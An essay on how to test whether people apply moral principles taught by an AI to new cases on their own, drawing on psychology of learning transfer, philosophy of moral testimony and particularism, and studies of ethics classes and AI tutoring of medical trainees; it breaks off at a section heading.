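# Testing whether people can apply moral reasoning learned from an AI to new cases on their own

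## What it means to carry a moral lesson to a new case

Psychologists call it transfer when learning in one setting affects performance in another. Transfer has become relevant to moral advice because people now discuss moral problems with AI systems, which can give a verdict on a case and explain the reasons for it. After several of these discussions, a person may judge new cases in the same way on her own. Experiments can test whether she does and what she relies on when she does, and psychologists have studied transfer for more than a century.

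Suppose an invented learner, Ines, spends an evening discussing ten cases with an AI, all about whether to pass on something told in confidence. The AI applies one rule throughout: keep a confidence unless silence would leave someone exposed to serious harm that telling could prevent. Most of the cases take place at work. In one, a colleague is secretly looking for another job, and the AI advises silence. In another, a forklift driver is hiding his blackouts, and the AI advises telling the supervisor. By the tenth case, Ines agrees with every verdict and finds the reasons convincing. A week later, a neighbour tells her in confidence that he has disconnected the carbon monoxide alarm in the flat he rents out because it kept going off. Ines now has to decide, without the AI, whether to tell the tenants.

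Her ten agreements are a poor guide to what she will do, because each time the AI gave her a verdict and its reasons, and she only had to accept them. She may have learned the principle, meaning a general statement of which facts count, in which direction and under what conditions. But she would have agreed just as readily if she had only memorised the ten verdicts, or had learned a simpler rule that happens to fit all ten cases, such as "speak up when a workplace is unsafe".

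In *Why Direct Instruction Earns a C- in Transfer*, Schwartz describes a problem familiar to teachers, in which students do well on chapter tests but then cannot work out which of their concepts apply elsewhere. Students taking a chapter test already have part of the answer, because they know every question draws on that chapter. People have much more of the answer when an AI tells them its verdict on a moral case.

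Practice can also hide differences between learners. In 1908 the American psychologist Charles Judd had schoolboys throw darts at a target under water, where refraction makes the target appear to be in a different place. He explained refraction to half of them beforehand. The explanation made little difference at first, but when Judd moved the target to another depth, the boys who had heard it adjusted better. In *Rethinking Transfer*, Bransford and Schwartz (1999) cite Judd's work as evidence that it is better to learn with understanding than to copy a fixed procedure. They add that two ways of learning can produce equal results on a memory test but quite different results on a test of transfer.

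### Near and far, surface and structure

In moral judgement, transfer means using what one learned from some cases to judge cases that were not part of the lesson. The cases Ines discusses with the AI are training cases, and a new case she later judges without it is a test case. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, call transfer near when the two contexts are very similar and far when they seem remote. A case about a crane operator who hides his failing eyesight would require near transfer, and the neighbour's alarm lies somewhere between near and far. A case about a priest in a nineteenth-century novel who hears of a planned poisoning would require far transfer, because the subject, setting, time and form have all changed.

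Surface features are details that do not affect the verdict under the taught principle, such as the names, the wording, or whether the case involves a forklift or an alarm. Structural features are the facts that decide the verdict under that principle. In these cases, they are how serious the harm is and whether telling could prevent it. A small edit can change the structure while leaving the surface almost untouched. For example, if the flat is empty and the neighbour will fit a new alarm before anyone moves in, Ines should keep quiet under the principle. The same detail can be a surface feature under one principle and a structural feature under another. If the AI had taught that people owe more loyalty to colleagues than to neighbours, whether the person is a colleague or a neighbour would be a structural feature.

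The best-known early claim about transfer comes from Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, who in 1901 opposed the doctrine of formal discipline, the view that hard subjects such as Latin strengthen the mind in general. In one of their studies, as Bransford and Schwartz describe it, people practised judging the areas of rectangles, with feedback, and then judged circles and triangles. The practice helped little with the new shapes. Thorndike concluded that transfer depends on "identical elements" in the two tasks, and that most tasks share too few for much transfer to occur.

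How much transfer Thorndike's claim allows depends on what counts as an element. If elements are things like forklifts and supervisors, Ines has little to carry to her neighbour's flat. But Perkins and Salomon point out that an identical element can be very abstract. Arteries and electrical networks both branch because both must deliver something to a region point by point. Ines's training cases and the alarm also share an abstract element, a preventable serious harm, so Thorndike's claim does not rule out far transfer. The learner still has to notice the shared element, though, and people are often bad at this. Perkins and Salomon describe research using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, and a logically identical puzzle about monsters passing globes to one another. People who had worked on one version usually failed to see its connection with the other until someone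 pointed it out.

### The radiation problem

Gick and Holyoak (1980) studied this failure in detail in *Analogical Problem Solving*. They used a problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker, in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines under the roads will go off beneath a large force but not a small group, so he divides his army and sends small groups down different roads to arrive together. The two texts share almost no surface details, but the general's plan also solves the medical problem.

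Of 50 students who read no story, 8% found the solution. Of 47 who read about the general, were told that the story might help and could look back at it, 76% found all or part of the solution. A third group read a version in which the general splits his army to stage an impressive parade. The setting and the description of his plan stayed nearly the same, but his problem no longer resembled the doctor's, and the rate fell to 49%. So the students drew on the structure of the general's problem as well as the wording of his plan.

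In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak tested whether students would use the general's story without a hint. Students memorised it along with two unrelated stories, as a recall exercise, and turned to the radiation problem after a short break. Of the 12 students told that one of the stories might contain a hint, 11 (92%) solved the problem. Of the 15 told nothing, 3 (20%) solved it. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and said they had not considered the stories, so perhaps only one student made the connection unaided. Yet both groups remembered the general's story about equally well, recalling on average 32 and 34 of its 43 statements. The groups were small, but the difference in solution rates was very large, and Bauernschmidt later replicated the effect of the hint in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*.

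The hint didn't mention rays, armies or convergence. It only directed the students to something they already had in memory. So people can know a solution and be able to adapt it to a new problem, yet still fail to think of it when they need it. If Ines misjudges the alarm case, she may never have learned the rule, or she may know it and not have thought of it. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by asking her twice, first without comment and then with a reminder of her evening with the AI. Only her first answer is evidence of what she does on her own.

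A failure to apply the lesson is harder to detect in moral cases than in the radiation problem. A student who does not think of the general's story usually fails to find the converging rays, and the failure is obvious. But if Ines does not think of the lesson, she will still have an opinion about the alarm, based on what she believed before, and it may well match the AI's.

In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) looked for ways to help people notice the connection. When people read a single story, asking them to summarize it, stating the underlying principle or adding a diagram helped little. Two stories worked better. Students read about the general and about a fire chief who puts out a blaze by having a circle of people throw their buckets of water at once, then wrote down how the stories were alike. They produced more solutions than students with one relevant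 story, both before and after a hint, and those who best described the common structure were the most successful.

Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether students benefited from comparing stories or just from reading them. Before any hint, 47% of the students who compared two stories solved the radiation problem, against 16% of those who read the same stories without comparing them. The advantage disappeared in a second experiment, where students either spent half an hour on an unrelated questionnaire before they met the problem or came back a week later to a different room. The table shows these results beside those of 1980; the rows on two stories come from Catrambone and Holyoak.

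| What the students did first | Solved before a hint | Solved in total, with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Read no story | 8% | no hint given |
| Memorised the general's story and two unrelated ones | 20% | 92% (separate group) |
| Memorised the general's story alone | 43% | 76% |
| Read two stories without comparing them | 16% | 74% |
| Compared two stories | 47% | 68% |
| Compared two stories, then did other work for half an hour | 11% | 71% |
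| Compared two stories, then waited a week | 7% | 47% |

About 10% of such students solve the problem with no story at all, so the unprompted rates in the last two rows amount to no transfer. Many students still remembered the idea, since they could use it once someone reminded them. A test given right after Ines's conversation with the AI would therefore probably overstate her ability to apply the lesson unprompted later. Catrambone and Holyoak did eventually get unprompted transfer after a week, by giving students three stories, asking them detailed questions about the relevant parts and rewording the radiation problem to stress a feature it shared with the stories. Anyone who writes moral test cases should be wary of such rewording, because a case that opens with "a secret that puts others in serious danger" gives Ines part of what she is supposed to recall on her own.

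People carry over bad ideas too. In another of their 1980 experiments, Gick and Holyoak asked students to devise their own plans for the general. Of the 24 who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 10 later suggested spreading the rays out over time, which would not save the healthy tissue. Only 3 of the other 21 did so. The instructions asked for every idea, even rejected ones, so some of these students may not have believed the proposal would work. Still, if the AI changed Ines's later verdicts, that would not by itself show that she had learned the principle, since she could have carried over a mistaken rule instead.

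### Nine ways for a case to be far away

The words "near" and "far" are too coarse for results like these. A week's delay, a new room and a new subject all make a case more distant, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect. In *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, Barnett and Ceci (2002) argue that a century of research had done so little to settle whether far transfer occurs because researchers had been comparing "apples and oranges" in this way. Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy has nine dimensions, three for what a person transfers and six for the context. The examples in the table apply them to Ines.

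| | Dimension | What could vary for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Learned skill | She takes away a fixed list of questions, or a general principle |
| Content | Performance change | She answers faster, answers more accurately, or goes about the case differently |
| Content | Memory demands | Someone reminds her of the rule, or she has to think of it herself |
| Context | Knowledge domain | The case concerns factory work, or medicine |
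| Context | Physical context | She sits where she had the lesson, or stands in a stairwell |
| Context | Temporal context | An hour has passed, or a year |
| Context | Functional context | She is doing an exercise, or deciding what to do in earnest |
| Context | Social context | She decides alone, or among friends who disagree |
| Context | Modality | She reads the case, or hears it from the neighbour |

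Every study has a position on each of the nine dimensions, so Barnett and Ceci consider it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer, meaning one number for how much lessons help in distant situations. If one study changed the subject within a single session and another kept the subject but waited a year, their average would describe neither situation. Barnett and Ceci see substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but think researchers have yet to test the critical conditions for many of the main questions. A researcher who reports far transfer in Ines should therefore say on which dimensions the test cases were far from the lesson and on which they matched it.

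### Whether transfer is rare

Some psychologists draw a bleaker conclusion from the same literature. Douglas Detterman, whom Bransford and Schwartz quote at length, argued in 1993 that most studies fail to find transfer and that the rest find it only by using very generous criteria. He thought nothing since 1901 had contradicted Thorndike's view that transfer is rare and that its likelihood depends on how similar the two situations are. The experiments with the general give Detterman some support. Most students failed without a hint, and a sceptic can fairly say that those who succeeded with one didn't transfer the lesson entirely on their own, because the hint told them that one of the stories might help.

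Detterman defined transfer as the degree to which a person repeats a behaviour in a new situation. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears (2005), in *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, reply that this is too narrow, because someone who has understood a lesson will often adapt her response to the new setting. This objection is especially strong for moral principles. If Ines's last three training cases all ended in disclosure and she recommends disclosure again in the next case, she has repeated a behaviour, but she has got the rule wrong if the secret in that case is harmless.

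Bransford and Schwartz also criticize the tests used in most experiments, which they call sequestered problem solving. Like a jury shut away from outside information, the learner must answer without books or colleagues and without a chance to try something and revise it. Bransford and Schwartz accept that such tests have their place, and even that transfer in Detterman's sense is relatively rare. But they want researchers also to measure preparation for future learning, meaning how well earlier learning equips a person to learn something new. In their main illustration, fifth-graders and college students planned how to save the bald eagle in their state. Both groups did badly, and none of the college students mentioned, for instance, the risk that baby eagles will imprint on the humans who feed them. When asked what they would want to find out, the fifth-graders asked how big eagles are and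 what they eat, while the college students asked which ecosystems support eagles and what had threatened them. Schwartz and colleagues later gave the task to school principals, whose plans were mostly unworkable too, but who distrusted their own analogies and began looking for information online.

This evidence is rather thin. College students differ from ten-year-olds in much besides their schooling, and the researchers inferred from the better questions that better learning would follow, without measuring it. The idea is still easy to apply to Ines by letting her ask for facts before she gives a verdict on the alarm. If she asks whether anyone sleeps in the flat and whether the tenants know, she is looking for the structural features, and she may have learned something that a wrong verdict would conceal. If she asks how long she has known the neighbour, she is probably relying on something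 other than the rule. Her questions cannot replace the verdict, because she may ask the right things and then misjudge the answers.

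## Deciding what the learner should have acquired

The rule Ines heard is too loose, because it would let her tell the tenants about the disconnected alarm even if talking to the neighbour would persuade him to reconnect it. To find out what someone learned from an AI, an experimenter needs a stricter rule and must choose the features of the training cases deliberately.

Suppose an AI teaches the invented principle that a person may break a confidence only if someone else faces serious harm and nothing less intrusive would prevent it. The AI advises disclosure when both conditions hold and silence otherwise. The lesson consists of twelve training cases, all set in clinics. Both conditions hold in six. For example, a patient with infectious tuberculosis works in a nursery, refuses treatment, and will neither stay at home nor warn his employer, so the AI advises his doctor to tell the health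 authority. Neither condition holds in the other six. In one of these, a patient with a slight cold plans to go to his sister's birthday dinner, and the doctor could ask him to keep his distance, so the AI advises her not to phone the sister.

Three people take this lesson. Petra learns the principle. Malik remembers the verdict in each case, and when he meets a new case, he repeats the verdict from the training case it most resembles. Sofia learns a shortcut, "disclose if the harm is serious". A week later, an examiner retests them on the same twelve cases without the AI, and all three score 100%.

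### Why the training cases cannot separate them

Two conditions can combine in four ways, but the lesson includes only cases where both hold or neither does. A rule that depends only on these conditions fits the lesson if it recommends disclosure when both hold and silence when neither does, whatever it recommends when only one holds. Four rules therefore fit: disclose when both conditions hold, disclose when the harm is serious, disclose when nothing gentler would work, and disclose when at least one condition holds. Petra's principle and Sofia's shortcut are among them. A longer lesson of the same kind would not help, because the same four rules would still fit after twelve hundred cases. Rules about other details may fit too. If the patients in the disclosure cases were the only ones who refused to cooperate, "disclose when the patient is stubborn" would also score 100%.

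Asking for reasons doesn't solve the problem, because the AI explained every verdict and Malik may have memorised the explanations too. Sofia can say that the children in the nursery faced serious harm, which is true and was part of the AI's reason. If the examiner asks whether anything gentler would have worked, she will correctly say no, although this played no part in her verdict. The examiner would discover this by asking what the doctor should have done if the patient had agreed to stay at home, but that would be a new case.

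The examiner could also ask each learner to state the rule. That might reveal that Sofia hasn't learned the principle, but Malik could recite the AI's sentence, and Petra might word the principle badly and still apply it well. So the examiner needs new cases, including some in which the harm is serious but a gentler remedy than disclosure exists, because Petra would then recommend silence and Sofia would recommend disclosure. The examiner also has to decide what a right answer would show about the learner.

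### Hills's six abilities

Philosophers who write about moral testimony, the practice of taking someone's word on a moral question, have tried to say what Petra has and Malik lacks. Alison Hills calls it moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) says that a person understands why a moral claim *p* is true if they believe *p*, believe that *q* is the reason why, and have six abilities. In the table, *p* is the claim that the doctor may report the patient with tuberculosis, and *q* is the fact that the children face serious harm that no gentler step would prevent. The letters *p′* and *q′* stand for the verdict and the reason in a similar case.

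| Ability | In the example | What a test on new cases shows |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | Follow the AI's account of why the doctor may report him | Nothing, since the AI is gone |
| Explain why *p* in one's own words | Explain it to a friend | Nothing |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Hear the facts about the nursery and judge that the doctor may report him | Nothing, since this is a training case |
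| Conclude *p′* from *q′* | Hear the facts of a new case and judge it | The verdict is direct evidence |
| Given *p*, supply *q* | Say why the doctor may report him | Nothing |
| Given *p′*, supply *q′* | Hear that disclosure is right in a new case and say why | Evidence, if the examiner supplies the verdict and asks for the reason |

An examiner could also ask about the old cases, but Malik could answer those from memory. If the new cases really are new, the two abilities involving *p′* and *q′* are the only ones on the list that he cannot fake this way.

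Hills borrows an example from the philosopher Karen Jones that shows how a person can have the other abilities but lack these. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and racism. He can pick out blatant instances and can sometimes see why a subtler one counts when someone explains it. But he is bad at applying the words "sexist" and "racist" to new cases by himself.

Even the ability to judge new cases is narrow in this definition. Hills asks only that the new case be similar to the old one, without saying how similar, so near transfer might be enough. She also describes a person who already has the information *q′* and draws the conclusion from it. In practice, a doctor first has to find the two relevant facts among fifty others. A learner might reason correctly from a summary of the case but overlook the same facts in a patient's rambling account.

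Hills adds that understanding is factive, meaning that nobody can understand why something is true if it is false. If the AI's principle wrongly implies that the doctor should stay silent, Petra does not understand why he should stay silent, because he should in fact speak. Her fidelity score, which measures how often her verdicts match what the taught principle implies, would be just as high as if the principle were correct. A high score on new cases can therefore support the claim that Petra took on the AI's principle, but the experimenter would need separate grounds for thinking the principle correct before calling this moral understanding.

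### Whether telling people is enough

According to Hills, moral understanding is like a practical skill. People usually cannot pass it on just by telling, and a learner has to develop the abilities through practice. If that is right, a learner who only agrees with the verdicts and reasons an AI supplies will seldom become someone like Petra.

The best-known example comes from an earlier paper by Hills. Mary has thought about vegetarianism for a long time, and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern animal farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. Hills thinks Eleanor now knows why eating meat is wrong but doesn't understand it, because she cannot say whether the same reason applies to fish, or to animals kept in better conditions.

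Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, accepts that Eleanor is worse placed than Mary but explains this differently. Mary knows how crowded the stalls are, how farmers separate animals from their young and what happens on the way to slaughter. Eleanor knows almost none of this. Sliwa holds that understanding why an act is wrong means knowing enough about why it is wrong, so Eleanor could catch up through many conversations with Mary over several weeks.

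Both accounts imply that Eleanor will do badly on the question about fish, so her failure doesn't show which account is right. Sliwa's explanation still matters to anyone writing a test. A learner may hold the AI's principle exactly as it was taught and still advise silence about the nursery worker, because he doesn't know that tuberculosis spreads through the air. The examiner would then be measuring medical knowledge. She can avoid this by including the necessary facts in each case without saying which ones matter.

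Stephen Grimm, another philosopher whom Sliwa discusses, doubts that telling people more would be enough. Someone can explain a mathematical proof to me, and I can accept each step on trust without seeing how the theorem depends on them. Sliwa answers that accepting a sentence is not the same as learning what the speaker knows. She imagines two people who hear that a friend has died of small cell carcinoma. One is a doctor and can rule out several other lung cancers, while the other learns little more than that it was cancer and not a car crash. Her answer explains why the same words teach people different amounts, but it doesn't show that someone who has learned everything the words can teach can then judge the next case.

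Sliwa distinguishes an instance of understanding from the capacity to reach such instances. In another of her examples, Samir has a bad feeling about his best friend's new boyfriend and doesn't know whether to say so. He sees the considerations on both sides but cannot weigh them, so he asks someone whose judgement he trusts, who tells him that his friend's well-being matters more. Samir plausibly now understands why he should speak, although someone else did the weighing. That would be an instance of understanding, and his talk with the adviser corresponds to a training case. A transfer test would have to check whether he could do the weighing himself when he has doubts about another friend's boyfriend.

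Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, compares learning to apply a moral concept with learning to read X-rays. A trainee has to see many X-rays before she can tell a sign of disease from a harmless blotch, and in doubtful cases she does well to ask her supervisor. Someone who cannot tell when an email is rude may get better at it by relying on a friend's verdicts. If so, taking advice is itself a kind of practice. Hills's position is compatible with this, since she thinks some people should develop their understanding by using the abilities they have, perhaps with a virtuous person's advice.

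Their remaining disagreement is partly empirical, and neither philosopher offers data on it. Sliwa's comparison is plausible, but it also suggests how the practice could go wrong. A trainee whose X-rays of diseased lungs all came from the same machine could learn to recognise the machine rather than the disease, and Sofia has done much the same with the twelve clinic cases.

### What a verdict can hide

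People who judge well may also have some of the abilities on Hills's list without the others. Sliwa describes Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing in any situation because she responds to what matters in it. When someone asks her for a reason, she may just shrug and say that it would be unkind not to help. She may also be poor at abstract scenarios. Sliwa thinks Julie has deep moral understanding, but Hills thinks moral understanding requires the ability to explain.

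A defender of Hills can reply that we expect someone with moral understanding to be a good adviser, and an adviser must be able to explain. Sliwa answers that Julie can advise without explaining. If a friend dreads a family reunion with a quarrelsome relative, Julie can ask questions that help him notice what he had overlooked. The disagreement is partly about what the word "understanding" should cover, but it is still a good reason for the examiner to score verdicts and explanations separately. With a single combined score, she could not tell Julie from someone who explains well but judges badly. Separate scores would not help, though, if Julie's judgement failed whenever she read about a situation instead of being in it.

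Verdicts can also mislead a tester about what a learner understands. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, describes Anna, a journalist about to leave for a war zone. If she tells her family where she is going, they will lie awake worrying, and if she evades their questions, she will have to lie. She thinks it through and decides to lie. Dishaw stipulates that this is the wrong choice, so Anna cannot understand why it is right. But she saw that lying counted against one option and her family's distress against the other, and she gave weight to both. Her colleague Xavier faces the same choice and gives no weight to his family's distress. If Xavier tells his family everything, he makes the right choice, and a test that scores only verdicts will pass him and fail Anna.

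Dishaw argues that Anna grasps how people's distress bears on what to do now, and Xavier does not. A defender of Hills's picture might say that Anna understands a general moral fact, such as why it is normally wrong to cause people distress, but Dishaw replies that Xavier may understand that too. An examiner could look for the grasp that Anna has by asking which facts counted for and against disclosure, then changing one of them. If the nursery worker offers to stay at home until he is no longer infectious, a learner with some understanding should at least become less inclined to report him, even if she still reaches the wrong verdict.

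Someone can explain a moral judgement well and still fail in the same way. Dishaw imagines a hedge fund manager who can say exactly why it would be wrong to raise the price of a medicine that people desperately need, but who doesn't treat its wrongness as a reason against doing it. Dishaw compares him with a second manager, who concludes that he should leave the price alone and then gives in to greed. Only the second has drawn the right conclusion about what to do, which answers the objection that the first understands perfectly well and simply doesn't care. An examiner who is interested in decisions should therefore ask "Should the doctor tell?" rather than "Would it be wrong to tell?" Neither question tests what a learner would do with a real patient's secret.

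### Whether there is a principle to learn

The example so far has assumed that moral judgement in such cases can follow a principle. Moral particularists doubt that it needs to. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, sets out the view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Particularism*. He allows that there may be some moral principles but denies that sound moral thinking depends on them. His central claim is the holism of reasons, the view that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against the act.

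Dancy begins with an example from outside morality. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and vice versa, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. I no longer have any reason to believe it is red, not even one that other reasons outweigh. Reasons for action can change in the same way. An act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favour for someone protesting against a law that should not exist.

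The confidentiality rule looks vulnerable to this argument. Suppose a patient tells a nurse in confidence that he has been stealing small sums from the ward's coffee fund, and tells her only so that she will feel unable to report him. A particularist could say that his confiding in her gives her no reason to keep quiet. The AI's principle requires silence, because there is no threat of serious harm. If the particularist is right, Petra will misjudge this case because she learned the lesson well, and her mistake will count as a success on a fidelity score.

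Generalists, who think that moral judgement depends on principles, can reply by making the principle longer. The AI could add "unless the speaker confided in order to silence the listener". Dancy discusses the same move for promises, where a generalist might say that a promise gives a reason to act unless the act is immoral, someone extracted the promise by force, and so on. He objects that such additions have no obvious end and aren't themselves reasons. The fact that nobody forced me to promise, for example, is an enabling condition. It must hold for the promise to give me a reason to keep my word, but it doesn't itself count in favour of keeping it. The distinction matters for a theory of reasons but makes little difference to an examiner, who can work out what the longer principle implies without deciding which clauses state reasons.

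Generalists also deny that holism leads to particularism. They argue, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), that a reason's force may vary with context in ways a principle can state. The AI's principle can be read as an example. Serious harm counts in favour of breaking the confidence when nothing gentler would prevent the harm, and arguably doesn't when a quiet word would be enough. Dancy answers that under holism any principle that fit all the cases would be a "cosmic accident". That would be a serious objection to a moral theory, but a test could still use the principle, because a principle that fits by accident still implies a verdict on every case.

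Other generalists accept that many reasons vary but hold that some do not. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that the reasons in Dancy's examples are not ultimate. He finds it hard to see how the suffering an act causes to a non-rational being could ever fail to count against the act. The coffee thief fits this pattern. Perhaps confidences matter because people need to be able to trust one another, and a man who uses a confidence as a trap has no claim on that trust. In that case, the variable reason to keep a confidence depends on a deeper reason that stays constant, and the AI taught a rule of thumb when it could have taught the deeper reason.

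A rule of thumb may still be worth teaching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles that explain why acts are right from principles that help people decide. For example, "buy low and sell high" describes success on the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful advice. Even Dancy, who thinks principles are crutches at best, could ask whether someone has learned to use a rule of thumb.

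### What a particularist could test

Dancy admits that particularists find it hardest to explain how people learn from moral experience. A teenager who has never seen the point of tact may come to see it in one situation and then be tactful in others. A generalist can say that the teenager extracted a principle. Dancy answers that experience teaches him what to look out for and what difference a feature can make, but not what difference it must make. Since tact mattered last time, he has reason to check whether it matters now.

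An examiner can test for this by giving the learner a long, untidy case and asking which facts bear on the decision and in which direction. She can also let the learner ask for facts first, as with Ines and the alarm. Malik would do badly if he only looked for a resemblance to an earlier case, and so would Sofia, who doesn't look for gentler remedies once she has found a serious harm. The examiner could then present two cases that look alike, such as the coffee thief and a patient who confesses the same thefts out of shame, and ask whether they deserve the same verdict. A generalist might want the learner to justify different verdicts with a principle that covers all similar cases, while a particularist could accept "he only told her to keep her quiet" as a complete answer.

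Good performance on such a test would not show whether particularists or generalists are right about morality. Some particularists compare good moral judgment to simply seeing what a situation calls for. Generalists point out that people can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar has rules. A learner who handles every new case well but cannot say how may be following a principle she has never put into words, or no principle at all.

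The dispute affects how answers are marked. Suppose a fourth learner agrees with Petra about everything except the coffee thief, whom he would report. His answer is wrong if the experimenter meant to teach the AI's principle, but it may be better than Petra's if the aim was to teach people to notice what matters. The experimenter has to choose between these aims before the lesson, because afterwards she could count his answer as a success or a failure to suit the result she hoped for.

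## Choosing how the AI teaches: what has carried over from ethics classes and AI tutoring

After choosing a principle and a set of training cases, an experimenter must decide how the AI will teach with them. In the case of the patient with tuberculosis who works in a nursery, the AI could simply tell the learner that the doctor may report him. It could add that this is because the children face serious harm and nothing less drastic would protect them. It could instead withhold its verdict, ask what might happen if the doctor kept quiet and what else she could try, and let the learner decide. Or it could pair the case with one in which the same patient agrees to stay at home until he is no longer infectious, and ask why the doctor should report him in the first case but not the second.

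A learner who hears only verdicts has to work out the rule from examples. If the AI also gives reasons, it puts the rule into words, which Malik could memorise. Questions and comparisons make the learner do more of the reasoning herself, and she may do it badly. None of the studies below taught one moral principle in all four ways and then tested people on new cases without the AI. The evidence comes from separate studies of ethics classes taught by people and of AI tutoring in medicine, mathematics and board games.

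### A class on eating meat

Researchers often evaluate ethics courses with tests that Malik or Sofia might pass. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) discusses a 2017 meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues of studies of ethics instruction in the sciences. Almost all of the studies measured moral reasoning, moral attitudes or knowledge of standards, or used the Defining Issues Test, which gives people dilemmas and asks which considerations matter most. A test of standards resembles a chapter test, since students know which material it covers. A question about attitudes resembles asking Ines whether she agrees with the AI. The Defining Issues Test presents dilemmas from outside the course, but it scores the kind of consideration a person ranks highly. Petra and Sofia could both put the children's safety first and get the same score, even though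 they would disagree whenever a gentler remedy existed.

Schwitzgebel and his co-authors complained instead that the meta-analysis did not look at behaviour. They ran their own experiment in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half of the discussion groups covered the ethics of eating meat and the rest covered charitable giving. The students in the meat groups read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that eating meat is wrong, and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch a video that included footage of factory farms. Of the four formats, this lesson is closest to a verdict with reasons, although the discussion also covered objections.

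Cokelet and Singer expected the students to buy less meat. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference, because in his earlier research philosophy professors condemned meat-eating more than other professors did but reported eating about as much of it. The researchers obtained records of campus food purchases for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a threshold meant to exclude snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Schwitzgebel and colleagues saw no sign that the effect faded, and estimate that it lasted at least several weeks.

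This is unusually good evidence that a short moral lesson can affect what people do later, but it has weaknesses. Students did not know which topic their group would get, but the researchers came close to random assignment only in the spring term. The teaching assistants chose their topics, and vegetarians led all the meat groups. In a second measure, students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Only a third used it, and in each group 10% of those who did bought a vegetarian or vegan item. With so few purchases, a difference of about six percentage points in either direction could have gone undetected.

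The experiment also can't show which part of the teaching worked. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27% among one teaching assistant's students to 59% among another's, and was only weakly correlated (−0.13) with the share of meat in later purchases. Some students may have accepted the argument, while others may have been disgusted by the video or liked their assistant and wanted to eat as she did. An AI teaching the same material would have no eating habits for students to copy.

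The students' lunch purchases also do not show whether they had learned a principle. Rachels argues that the meat industry causes great suffering and that our enjoyment of the taste does not justify it. A student who had learned this as a principle might also reconsider buying a coat with a fur collar. One who had learned only the verdict "factory-farmed meat is wrong" could still apply it in the canteen, where the setting and purpose were new but the subject was the same as in the lesson. The experiment therefore tells us more about whether students apply a moral lesson outside the classroom than about whether they extend it to other questions.

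### Verdicts with and without reasons

Medical training provides a cleaner test of whether examples can teach without an explanation. He, Li and colleagues (*Tool and tutor?*, 2025) taught 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital to judge whether nodules in lung scans were malignant. After an hour's lecture, the trainees watched a 25-minute video workshop on ten real cases. In one version, an AI system had outlined each nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven features, such as the nodule's volume. In the other, the same instructor discussed the same cases without the AI's output. The trainees then judged 30 new scans, half with the AI's help and half without.

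Among trainees who judged the new scans without the AI, those who had trained with its output were right 71.0% of the time, and the others 67.8%. This difference is a transfer effect, meaning the difference in later unaided performance on new cases between people taught by an AI and a named comparison group. The effect was 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3), or about one extra correct scan in thirty. Trainees who had the AI in both the workshop and the test scored 81.3%, about ten points higher than those who had it only in the workshop. That gap is a tool-removal cost, the difference between performance with and without the AI after the lesson. If the researchers had tested everyone with the AI switched on, they would mostly have measured the AI's help during the test rather than what trainees had learned.

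In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, one group's workshop showed only the outline of each nodule and the probability of cancer. These trainees later scored 82.4% on the last 15 of the 30 scans, while trainees who never saw any AI output scored 77.8%. So people can learn something from examples and verdicts even when the AI gives no reasons. The outlines did give trainees a little more than a bare verdict like "report him", because they showed novices where to look. The equivalent in the nursery case would be underlining the sentence about the patient's job.

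It is harder to tell whether reasons would have added anything. He and colleagues describe the reduced lesson as less beneficial than the full one, but they report a larger accuracy benefit for the reduced lesson (4.7 points) than for the full one (3.2 points). These figures come from different trainees and partly different scans, and no single experiment randomly assigned trainees to one lesson or the other, so the comparison is weak evidence in either direction. The seven measurements are also a poor stand-in for moral reasons. They describe the nodule but not how its volume bears on the diagnosis, whereas the AI in the confidentiality lesson explains exactly why the children's danger matters.

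The trainees may not have learned anything like a principle, either. He and colleagues think the trainees built a mental model from the examples, as a learning algorithm does from labelled data. A trainee might instead have matched each new scan to the most similar of the ten she remembered, as Malik does with clinic cases. The accuracy scores alone are compatible with either explanation. The group with the reduced lesson gave more correct answers, but their confidence matched their accuracy no better than it did for the trainees without AI.

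The largest gain came from a third arrangement, in which trainees had an ordinary workshop, judged 15 scans with the AI's full output beside each one, and then judged 15 more alone. They scored 87.7% on the last 15, ten points more than the trainees who had worked alone throughout. When they had the AI's output, they still had to decide about each scan themselves, and they did not simply copy it. They disagreed with the AI's classification 76% of the time when it was wrong and 14% of the time when it was right. A moral version would show Ines the AI's verdict and reasons, warn her that the AI might be mistaken, and require her to record her own verdict.

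### When the learner can just ask

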